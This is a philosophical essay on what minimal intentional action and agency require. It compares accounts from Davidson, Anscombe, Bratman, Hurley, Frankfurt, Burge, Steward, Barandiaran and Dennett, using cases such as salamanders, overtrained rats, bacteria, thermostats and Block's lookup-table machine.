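This doesn't help with the climber, who had no plan. Several philosophers say that for his letting go to be intentional, his desire would have to guide the movement as it happens. If he had been letting go on purpose, he would have worked his fingers harder on a sticky rope, and he would not have let go if he had remembered a safety latch that made it useless. Since his hands loosened from nervousness, neither fact would have made a difference. This account seems right but incomplete. Philosophers have not agreed on a full solution, and Davidson doubted that there was one.

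Guidance is also easy to find in animals. A salamander waits when a worm stops and steps when the worm moves again. But a thermostat also adjusts to the temperature, so this kind of adjustment doesn't show that the salamander has beliefs and desires, and we don't know whether it does. In the climber's case, we already know he has them and ask only whether they control what he does.

### Knowing what one is doing

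In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained intentional action through a question rather than a cause. She held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water to a house. Asked why again, he says that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside, which he thinks will help to bring world peace. Each answer adds a description under which he is acting intentionally, and the answers run from his means to his end. If he says he wasn't aware that he was pumping water, the question no longer applies to his action under that description.

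Anscombe concluded that an agent must know what they are doing, under every description that makes it intentional, and must know it "without observation". A woman writing on a board knows what she is writing without looking, though she would have to look to find out what someone else was writing. If she means to write "Tuesday" but writes "Thursday", the mistake is in the writing, and she should correct the word to match what she meant.

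Davidson objected with the case of a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know, or even confidently believe, that all ten are coming out legibly, but if they are, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and make more if any are illegible, he does know that he is making ten, just as someone can know that they are crossing a street before they reach the other side. If he has only one try, they argue, his success may be too lucky to count as intentional.

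The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from John Schwenkler that is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows that some are broken, but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He has full control over the pump, and it makes sense to ask him why he is filling the cistern, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. So Anscombe's requirement looks too strong. Davidson's weaker version requires only that agents know what they are doing under at least one intentional description. It is consistent with both examples, because each man knows that he is moving his arms.

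Anscombe allowed that animals act intentionally, even though they cannot answer "Why?" in words. Unlike a person, a cat cannot express an intention apart from acting on it. Her view is sensible, but it leaves open what a cat's knowledge of its own action would be. The efference copies in Freeman's account would give an animal advance information about its movements, but that is much less than knowing what the movements are for.

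### Intentions as plans

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a separate state from belief and desire. A person can spend months wanting clean teeth and believing that this requires a dentist, without going to one. On Bratman's account, an intention settles what the person will do, and the person organises later decisions around that choice.

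Suppose someone finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday and decides on Daytona Beach without coming to think it better. She can now stop comparing the two, ask which hotel to book and how long to stay, and ignore options that don't fit the trip. This only works if her intention is fairly stable, because she would have no reason to book anything if she expected to change her mind every morning.

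Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. A person can want both to stay in and to go out without being irrational. Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, gives the example of someone who intends to be ready in fifteen minutes while believing it will take at least half an hour. On Bratman's account, this person has made a mistake, because intentions must be consistent with one another and with everything the agent believes. He also thinks that someone who intends an end must settle on the means in time. By this standard, a coding agent's list of steps would be an intention only if it limited what the agent went on to consider.

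Not everyone thinks plans need a special state of mind. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the rational demands on a plan are the same as those on any action that takes time, such as making an omelette. Angelica Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet Bratman's conditions. But minimal intentional behaviour shouldn't depend on meeting those conditions, since Searle's pacing man acted intentionally without having made a plan.

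### Davidson's argument that animals have no beliefs

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot believe anything. He therefore did not apply his theory of action to such animals, though it seems to suit them quite well, since a hungry rat plausibly wants food and expects pressing to produce it. His argument, with some of the supporting steps written out, is as follows.

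1. A creature can have desires, intentions or other thoughts only if it has beliefs, and a good many of them.
2. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It can have the concept of belief only if it grasps that a belief may be mistaken, so that how things are can differ from how it takes them to be.
4. It can grasp this only if it communicates with others in a language.

If all four are true, a salamander has no beliefs and therefore no reasons. Davidson counted a movement as an action only if it was intentional under some description, so the salamander doesn't act at all.

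Davidson based the opening premise on the idea that beliefs come in large groups. When a dog barks up a tree, people say that it believes the cat is up there. Davidson thought this belief required many others, such as that cats are animals and that they persist through changes. He also thought that without speech, nobody could have adequate evidence that the dog has these other beliefs. A good reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, is that no two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so a strict version of this requirement would imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing.

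Davidson also asked how anyone could tell whether the dog thinks that the *cat* is in the tree or that the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard. David Armstrong replied that people who report a dog's belief usually mean only to say which animal and which tree it concerns, not how the dog thinks of them. Experiments can also narrow the options. If a salamander stalks a moving strip of card as readily as a worm, then "small moving thing" describes what it is responding to better than "worm" does. Davidson claimed only, and rightly, that the problem should shake our confidence in describing animals' thoughts.

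Davidson's argument for the second premise relies on surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. Davidson said that the man's surprise involves realising that his earlier belief was false, so the man must have the concept of belief. Peter Carruthers offers a simpler account. Something in the man's head compares the content "there is a coin in the pocket" with the content "there is no coin in the pocket", detects the conflict and makes him alert and attentive. He need not think about his beliefs *as* beliefs. Someone who expects milk and tastes orange juice is similarly startled before reflecting on their earlier belief. John Searle and Michael Tye likewise hold that a creature can revise its beliefs in response to evidence without having a concept of belief.

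Carruthers's account removes the main support for the premise, and without the premise Davidson's conclusion doesn't follow.

The third premise is fairly safe, since a belief by nature can be true or false. Davidson defended the last premise with an analogy. A man bolted to the earth could see in which direction an object lay, but Davidson thought the question of how far away it was would have no meaning for him. If he could move, he could view the object from two places and work out the distance. Davidson suggested that language provides a similar second viewpoint. Two speakers respond to the same object and sometimes disagree about it, which gives each of them the idea of being wrong.

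Davidson admitted that the analogy was not a proof. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds that it depends on the assumption that a creature can have a concept only if its experience gives it occasion to use the concept. Even if that is true, Ludwig argues, one creature can have two viewpoints by itself. For example, someone might think they see a man on a hillside, then walk closer and find a small withered tree. Since men don't turn into trees, the person has reason to conclude, without hearing from anyone else, that they were wrong before.

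Other animals might also supply the second viewpoint. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee went for food more often when its dominant rival had not seen it being hidden. In another test, chimpanzees failed to allow for a helper's false belief about which box held a reward, so it is doubtful that they grasp error. But Davidson needed to show that no creature without language could grasp it, which is a much stronger claim than that chimpanzees don't.

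### Reasons that work only in some places

Davidson was right that a creature which could never be mistaken would have no beliefs. Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* use the hammer orchid to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an animal is mistaken. Part of the orchid resembles a female wasp, and a male wasp spreads the orchid's pollen when he tries to mate with it. Whether he has made a mistake depends on what he was trying to do, and his behaviour on this one occasion doesn't settle that.

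Susan Hurley accepted that acting for a reason requires the possibility of mistake, but not that it requires language. Her one other condition was that an animal must be able to pursue one end by several means and use one means for several ends. It need not be able to apply its reasoning to every subject. In her hypothetical example, a monkey works out that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, but cannot make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. Such an animal would have what Hurley called "islands of practical rationality".

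Her best illustration is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen tested with two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount, so she kept getting the smaller one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number and got more sweets. When Boysen brought back the real sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

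Hurley thinks the numerals let Sheba use a reason that she couldn't use when she was looking at food. A rival explanation is that she already knew what to do but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile, much as Hershberger's chicks couldn't resist the sight of the cup. In a later experiment, Boysen gave chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If self-control were the whole problem, the sweets should have been especially tempting next to a numeral. Three chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, while one always favoured sweets and another always favoured numerals. This gives Hurley's reading some support, though from very few animals.

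People also have islands of rationality, reasoning well about some subjects and badly about others. In a test devised by Peter Wason, they see cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent get it wrong, but people do much better at a problem of the same form about catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting a requirement. Hurley's explanation is that people have general reasoning abilities but don't always use them.

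Hurley's account of mistakes is less convincing. She denies that a thermostat can make one, because nothing determines whether it has failed to reach one temperature or is pursuing another. She thinks an animal can, because its control systems are more complex and evolution has given them functions. But a thermostat's maker gives it a function too, and a faulty thermostat fails to perform it. So her distinction has to depend largely on complexity, and she doesn't say how much complexity is enough. She concedes that she has no conclusive argument, and fairly adds that philosophers have the same trouble explaining why a person's action counts as following one rule incorrectly and not another rule correctly.

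Hans-Johann Glock argues along similar lines that animals can act for reasons, as do Caroline Arruda and Daniel Povinelli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Glock's 2009 paper and Arruda and Povinelli's 2016 paper on chimpanzees as support for the view that some animals are sensitive to what follows from what without having words for it, and that chimpanzees at least can respond to reasons without thinking about their own thoughts. This separates acting for a reason from asking whether the reason is a good one. Human adults act for reasons all day but only occasionally ask whether those reasons are good, so it would be odd to require a chimpanzee to do both.

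Honeybees, whose brains are much smaller, show some evidence of this sensitivity. In a 2001 experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they learned to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the entrance. When the researchers used smells instead, the bees chose the matching smell without further training. They had apparently learned something like "pick the same one", which is more general than a response to a colour. The experiment doesn't show that the bees had a reason in Hurley's full sense, because the researchers didn't vary what the bees wanted.

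### Proto-intentions

Brozzo adapts Bratman's theory to creatures with a limited ability to make inferences. A person who intends to spend tomorrow writing may have to weigh an invitation to a country walk, a doctor's advice to exercise and an overdue book, and there is no fixed limit to what else might be relevant. Brozzo proposes a simpler state, the proto-intention. Like an intention, it represents an outcome and helps to bring it about. But it has to be consistent only with the animal's other proto-intentions for the same end and its information about how to reach that end in the current circumstances. For example, an animal that means to walk straight to a companion has to take account of a rock in the way but not of its plans for tomorrow.

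Brozzo discusses two experiments on how infants understand others. In one, infants of about a year watched a small circle "jump" over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was removed, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight, as if the detour no longer made sense. In the other, an adult failed to hand over a toy. Infants from nine months were more impatient when the adult was unwilling than when the adult was clumsy, whereas six-month-olds reacted to both in the same way. Infants may see others as having proto-intentions, but they could also be matching movements to outcomes without attributing any state of mind. Neither experiment tests whether the infants have proto-intentions of their own. Brozzo relies on Hurley's chimpanzees and monkeys for the claim that any creature has them, so the idea is useful but has little direct evidence.

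### The salamander and the infant

If Davidson's argument about language were sound, neither the salamander stalking its worm nor a one-year-old who pulls a blanket to bring a toy within reach would be acting. The child's tug would be no more an action than the fall of a dropped toy. It would also be hard to explain how children become agents, because they learn to talk partly by doing things with other people, which seems to require that they can already act.

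Without that argument, Davidson's 1963 theory gives a more reasonable answer. The child acts intentionally if she wants the toy and pulls the blanket because she expects that to bring it to her, and the same goes for the salamander and its worm. But we don't yet know whether either of them meets this condition. The youngest toddlers failed the devaluation test with cartoon clips, and salamanders have not been given one.

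Anscombe's account ties intentional action to being able to say why one is acting, which neither the salamander nor the child can do. Since she accepted intentional action in animals, this need not exclude them, but "intentional" then covers two rather different things, and what they have in common still has to be explained. Bratman's theory excludes the salamander, on present evidence, and probably the child. That is a minor problem if it is a theory of planning. As a theory of all intentional action, it would also exclude much of what adults do on the spur of the moment.

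Hurley's account probably includes the child if she would also reach round the blanket or crawl over it. It might include the salamander too, if the animal can likewise vary its means rather than follow a fixed routine. Brozzo's proto-intentions would apply to both under similar conditions. But an island can be so small that nothing distinguishes it from a reflex. An animal that could vary only how it catches worms, and only in two or three ways, would be a borderline case, and Hurley gives no rule for deciding it.

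This still seems the best account of minimal intentional behaviour, because we can use it to decide what to look for in an animal that cannot talk. It also keeps the idea that the animal's perceptions and intentions together give it a reason, though some philosophers think that the simplest agents don't need even that.

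## Agency with less than belief and desire

### Frankfurt's spider

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two spiders. One walks along the ground. The other's legs move in much the same way, but only because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a person who raises an arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts. If so, whatever explains the contrast in people has to apply to spiders too, so it can't be a reason, an intention or any other state that spiders lack.

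In causal theories such as Davidson's, what came before a movement determines whether it is an action, whereas Frankfurt focused on what happens during the movement. In his terms, a movement is purposive if something adjusts its course to make up for interference, and it is an action if the agent provides this guidance. The widening of a person's pupils in dim light is purposive but not an action, because it is guided by a mechanism in the person rather than by the person. Guidance doesn't require constant correction. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may never intervene, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to step in.

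Some philosophers add guidance to Davidson's theory to deal with the nervous climber, whereas *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's view as an alternative to causal theories. Frankfurt called any movement that an agent guides an intentional movement, but preferred to keep "intentional action" for what an agent does more or less deliberately. A walking spider therefore makes intentional movements without performing an intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the spider's walking as a low-level kind of active doing, above a sneeze or a blush.

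Frankfurt's argument depends on spiders having no intentions, an assumption that *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions. If spiders do have intentions, a causal theorist can say that those intentions explain both contrasts. Frankfurt could use a simpler animal as his example, but the simpler the animal, the less obvious it is that it acts at all.

A more serious problem is the thermostat, which also corrects for interference. Frankfurt could say that its corrections, like the pupil's, are not made by an agent. But he didn't explain what makes a correction the agent's own and not just the work of some mechanism inside it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on action reports recent attempts to explain this with executive functions, such as switching between tasks, holding information in memory and inhibiting a response. A thermostat has only one task, so it can't switch between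 tasks, whereas a spider might break off a hunt to escape from a wasp. This seems the right kind of answer, though it makes spiders' agency depend on what executive functions they have, which is also hard to determine.

### Burge and the whole organism

In 2009, the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that philosophers over-intellectualise agency when they require beliefs, desires or intentions, a view he developed in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thought that what he called primitive agency came before any ability to represent the world and is probably present even in single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia.

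Burge started from examples such as swimming, eating and mating, which are active whether a person, a fish or a paramecium does them. He suggested that in all of them the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way, and that the behavior comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. A paramecium is acting when it turns its body so that its mouth faces some food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge also excluded coughing, sneezing and shivering, which involve the whole animal and benefit it, because he thought they came from peripheral systems.

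It is hard to say what the central capacities are. For larger animals, Burge roughly equated them with control by the central nervous system. But that would include coughing, which the brainstem produces, and shivering, which the hypothalamus controls. Pollon (2019) shows in *Agency in the Natural World* that single cells are harder still. The nearest thing a paramecium has to a control centre is its nucleus. By switching genes on and off, the nucleus helps to regulate nearly everything in the cell, so on this reading all of the cell's behaviour would be action. If we count only what the nucleus controls directly, we exclude the central examples, such as a swimming alga turning toward light, which depends mostly on sensors and ion channels in the alga's outer membrane.

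Burge could reply that he was offering a rough guide, not a definition, and that the examples matter more than the formula. Pollon answers that the account would then be trivial, because no biological finding could count against it. That is a little harsh, since the examples do rule out theories on which only language users act. But they can't settle new cases such as the bacterium and the salamander.

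Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He thinks basic agency is the ability to move toward the best overall place, given several needs that may conflict. The plankton in Okasha's example responded mainly to light, but Pollon argues that the water flea *Daphnia*, which makes the same daily journeys, uses several senses and settles at a depth that balances its needs. However, the proposal requires an agent to change its location, so it fits a water flea better than a rat that stands still and presses a lever.

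Burge's view also leaves a gap between the paramecium and the person. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Burge readily attributes perception to animals but is as over-intellectual as his opponents about everything else. A hunting spider, for example, often loses sight of its prey on the way. Schwarz wants to say that the spider still represents where the prey is, or the path it has chosen, but Burge tends to insist that such representation must be perceptual. The *Portia* experiments weaken this example, since a simple rule seems to steer that spider. The general point still holds, because an animal that keeps pursuing something it can't currently sense needs more than perception and primitive agency.

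### Steward on settling

The philosopher Helen Steward comes closer to agreeing with Davidson. In *Animal Agency* (2009), she accepts that many animals may have nothing that should be called "belief", but denies that this stops them from being agents. She thinks the concept of an agent is older and simpler than the concept of belief, based partly on evidence from infants.

In 1995 Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues showed seven-month-olds a large object that moved toward another and stopped just short of it, after which the second object moved. The infants looked longer at this than at a version in which the objects touched, as if surprised that one thing could move another without contact. They showed no such surprise when people made the same movements. Infants this age seem to expect people, unlike objects, to move themselves.

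The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed that one system in infants starts to develop at six to eight months and represents agents as acting to bring something about, while a second system, which deals with beliefs and pretence, starts to develop in the second year. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra likewise suggested that one-year-olds reason about only an action, a goal and the obstacles in the way, and can infer any one of these from the other two. This would explain infants' responses to the jumping circle without assuming that they attributed thoughts to it.

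If these psychologists are right, people can think of something as an agent without thinking of it as a believer. But their evidence is about how infants sort what they see, and infants also treat a circle on a screen as an agent. Steward acknowledges the evidence's limits and says her case doesn't depend on it. She also cites psychologists who thought children would put robots in a category of their own, partly because robots coped so badly with holes and obstacles. That is a weak reason to exclude a machine, since engineers can make it cope better.

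The central idea of Steward's account is that an agent settles what its body does. When a cat decides whether to jump down from a wall, it settles the matter at that moment, and nothing had settled it before. A stone's fall, by contrast, is already determined by gravity and by whoever dropped it.

Steward can distinguish settling from choosing, which would bring belief and desire back in. Choosing usually means comparing options, whereas an animal can settle where its paw goes without comparing anything, just as people do when they shift in a chair. But Steward also holds that if earlier events had already fixed the movement, the animal would have had nothing left to settle, so on her view there could be no agents in a deterministic world. We cannot find out by experiment whether a cat's jump was fixed in advance. Showing that it was not fixed wouldn't be enough either, because a thermostat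 with a random switch would also be unpredictable, and it wouldn't be settling anything. Steward has to add that the animal itself makes the difference, which is what Frankfurt left unexplained.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A theory of agency could avoid this problem by first defining what makes something a self. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried this in *Defining Agency* (2009), requiring individuality, an asymmetry between the system and its surroundings, and norms. All three are easiest to see in a bacterium that swims toward sugar.

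*E. coli* changes direction by tumbling, which it does less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and each run between tumbles is equally likely to go up or down the gradient. If upward runs average two seconds and downward runs average one, an upward run gains 40 micrometres and a downward run loses 20. Together they take three seconds and move the bacterium 20 micrometres up the gradient, so it climbs at nearly 7 micrometres a second without knowing which direction has more sugar.

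Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium maintains the boundary between itself and the water by building its own membrane and repairing it with material from its food. With a thermostat, we decide whether the heater and the wiring count as part of it.

The second condition, which the paper calls interactional asymmetry, concerns who is responsible for the activity. The water pushes the bacterium around and the bacterium uses up sugar in the water, so each affects the other. But the bacterium also spends its own energy turning its flagella and changes how often it tumbles. If a current carried it to the same patch of sugar, it would benefit just as much without having done anything.

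Normativity means that the system regulates this activity by a standard of better and worse that comes from the system itself. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without food. By contrast, a cold room does not harm a thermostat, whose 20-degree target matters only to the people in the room.

The paper combines these conditions by defining an agent as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. The definition doesn't mention belief, desire or even a nervous system, and it isn't limited to living things. However, Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Barandiaran told a symposium this year that current AI systems fail the conditions.

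One worry is that the definition makes every cell an agent. A liver cell maintains itself, and a white blood cell even pursues bacteria. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude some cells, because a cell can maintain itself without adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings. But they accept much of the result, and say that even protocells, very simple precursors of cells, can be genuine agents. This is acceptable as long as nobody concludes that a white blood cell intends to catch a bacterium. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, treats the protocell as only the start of a development that leads to human autonomy.

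Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. This is a mistake by the standard of the bacterium's own survival, so that norm applies to it. But the norm doesn't seem to control the swimming, since the bacterium responds to the chemical whether or not it benefits. The rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants has a similar limitation. Defenders of bacterial agency can point out that *E. coli* also steers partly by changes in its own energy metabolism, which track its needs more directly. Even so, a system can actively meet its needs without acting because of what it will get.

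### Starting, correcting and stopping

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, go some way toward closing this gap by moving the norms from the chemistry of the cell to the organisation of behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, which makes it more likely to recur. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, they write. But an animal has many habits that depend on one another, much as the liver depends on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, and one that goes wrong can disrupt the rest. Success and failure can therefore matter to the animal's way of behaving as well as to its survival.

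On this account, a goal is a temporary attractor that organises the animal's movements and fits into a network of other goals. Freeman's theory also used attractors, but here the attractor includes the body and surroundings as well as the brain. Barandiaran and Rama give three requirements for behaviour that really has a goal.

1. It has a beginning that marks it out as an action directed at this goal.
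2. While it is under way, the animal compensates for disturbances or tries another approach.
3. It ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. The animal may register success and move on to something else, keep trying because it hasn't succeeded, or give up.

The salamander's hunt seems to meet the first two. To check the third, an experimenter could take the worm away halfway through, or let the salamander eat its fill first. If it kept stalking the empty spot, or kept hunting however full it was, the end of the hunt would have little to do with the goal.

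The third requirement is the most useful because the other accounts largely leave it out. Frankfurt's guidance concerns how a movement continues and Steward's settling concerns how it gets decided, but neither covers when an agent ought to stop.

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, a mistake that Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants of around eight to twelve months often reach for A anyway, particularly if they have to wait a few seconds.

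Barandiaran and Rama argue that these infants meet all three requirements, even though they may seem to have no goal and to be only repeating a reach that worked before. On their account, the error comes from a conflict within the infants' network of goals and practised movements. The reach to A counts as a mistake because the infant is after the toy and the practised movement works against that goal, whereas a marble that rolls to the wrong side of a bowl makes no mistake because it has no goal.

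This is plausible, but the error alone doesn't establish it. An infant who had only a reaching habit would also go to A. The infant's next move is more informative. If she lifts the cloth at A, finds nothing and searches somewhere else, she was probably after the toy, whereas an infant who just enjoys lifting cloths would be content. Experimenters could also let her grow bored with the toy before they hid it. Hurley describes a similar pattern when she writes that an intentional agent "can try, err, and try again".

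The thermostat is a problem here too, because in outline it meets all three requirements. It switches on when the room gets cold, compensates for an open window and switches off at 20 degrees. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that its goal doesn't belong to a network of activities that depend on that goal being met. If the thermostat fails, the room gets cold but nothing goes wrong for the thermostat. The three requirements therefore exclude the thermostat only when combined with the theory of self-maintenance, and someone who rejects that theory needs another way to exclude it.

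### Where intentional action begins

These simpler cases have become more central to the philosophy of action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary kinds, and she examines the minimal conditions that simpler behaviour must meet. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise says that the field needs an idea of purposive action less demanding than full intentional action. A cat that pounces and an infant who reaches for a toy may represent their goals in a form such as a map or a pattern of movement, rather than a sentence-like thought. They could then act for an outcome without the beliefs and desires that Davidson's account requires.

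The accounts disagree most about the cases at either end of this range. Some of the verdicts below are inferred from an account's wording because its author did not discuss the case. The last column gives the evidence on whether the behaviour depends on its outcome.

| Case | Frankfurt | Burge | Steward | Barandiaran and colleagues | Barandiaran and Rama | Does it depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
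| Thermostat switching on | No, corrects without an agent | No, not an organism | No | No, its standard is its owner's | No, nothing is at stake for it | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a gradient | Doubtful | Probably, the whole cell swims | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful, no clear start or end | Mostly not, some useless chemicals attract it |
| Spider walking to its prey | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably, if it can give up | Disputed |
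| Salamander stalking a worm | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Untested |
| Overtrained rat pressing a lever | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful, it goes on after the food loses its value | No, at that stage of training |
| Infant reaching for a hidden toy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, but poorly tested |

The overtrained rat is the most instructive case. It presses the lever just as much when the food disgusts it, so it isn't pressing to get the food. On Davidson's theory, the pressing might not be an action at all. That is hard to believe, because the rat guides its paw to the lever and would correct for a nudge. It makes more sense to say that the rat is acting, but not intentionally.

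Agency therefore seems to require less than intentional action. Guidance of movement by the whole animal is probably enough for agency, and whether bacteria count is partly a choice about how to use the word. The most defensible threshold for minimal intentional action is guidance that also depends on the outcome, so that the animal tries something else when one means fails, and stops when it has what it was after or no longer wants it. This requires some inner state that represents the outcome, but not language or a concept of belief. Rats meet this threshold early in training. Spiders and salamanders may meet it too, but the evidence so far about their hunting is also consistent with their only guiding their movements.

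Writers will probably continue to define agency differently, partly because they use the concept for different purposes. According to Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, Okasha's most minimal concept requires only that the force behind the action be internal, a condition that a clockwork mouse would meet. That may be enough for a biologist comparing moving things, but someone deciding whom to hold responsible needs a much stricter concept. Facal reports that at the 2026 symposium the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on them. He suggested asking which of these matters for the question at hand. The overtrained rat suggests that even his first two levels leave a gap, because an animal could act for an outcome without having full beliefs.

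Some of the disagreement is substantive. One camp thinks a salamander's hunting can go wrong because natural selection gave it the function of catching food. Barandiaran and Rama think it can go wrong because of how the animal maintains itself now. Suppose an exact copy of a salamander formed by chance and then missed a worm. On the first view the copy hasn't failed, because it has no evolutionary history, while on the second it has failed just as an ordinary salamander would. *Situated Agency* (McGann 2014) raises the further possibility that agency is only something observers ascribe. A devaluation test would give the same result for the copy and the original, so it could show whether each was hunting for the sake of the food, but not which of these theories is right.

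## When an observer may attribute goals

The chance copy of a salamander would stalk worms just as the original does, and an observer could predict both equally well by assuming that they want worms. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that anything whose behavior can be predicted well in this way has beliefs and desires, so on his view the copy has them too, whatever its history. Other philosophers require more than successful prediction. Computer scientists have recently turned several versions of the idea into formulas that can be applied to programs.

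### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

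Attributing goals to people predicts their behavior very well. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction from the motions of particles, a physicist would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

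The stance also works, less impressively, on clams, chess computers and thermostats. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always "wants" the best path to the ground. Dennett saw no point in separating things that really have beliefs from things that people merely treat as if they did. To have beliefs, he wrote, is just "being a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy".

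Dennett attributes goals to an object only when the intentional stance adds predictive power. Without this condition, everything would seem to qualify. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excluded it because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

Dennett counted the thermostat as having beliefs, but only barely. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and output, so its inner states have very little to do with heat in particular. Dennett then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and so ties its states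 more closely to heat and to that room. He thought real belief does not begin at any particular point in this process.

### Block's lookup table

If Dennett is right, how a thing produces its behaviour doesn't matter in itself. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that it does. Programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up.

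Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would answer anything sensibly. Any clever pun it made would be one a programmer had thought of beforehand. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

Block was attacking the idea, which he took from Alan Turing's test for thinking machines, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. His machine is also a problem for Dennett. If its programmers had given it the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give, an observer could predict it well by assuming it had her beliefs, so by Dennett's criterion it would have them.

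One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. Block takes an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett had little patience with such examples, and *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes him calling a later thought experiment a descendant of Block's "Giant Lookup Table fantasy". *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

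Block seems right that thought can't be defined as successful prediction if two things could behave alike in every situation while only one of them was thinking. But his example does little to weaken prediction as evidence of thought in things that exist. Dennett pointed out that the number of situations a versatile system has to handle grows explosively, so anything as small as a brain must be using general principles rather than a list of responses.

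That defence gets weaker as the range of behaviour shrinks. A table with two entries could run a thermostat. A rat or a program that does well in twenty familiar situations might also be relying on stored responses, so the observer needs to see what it does in situations new to it.

### Real patterns

Another objection to Dennett, which he credits to Robert Nozick, is that whether an observer needs to attribute beliefs and desires depends on how the observer can make predictions. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to predict what people do. People might then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't make that calculation.

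Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move. He could have placed the same order with countless different movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Unless the Martians group these movements as ways of ordering 500 shares, they won't see why swapping one for another makes no difference.

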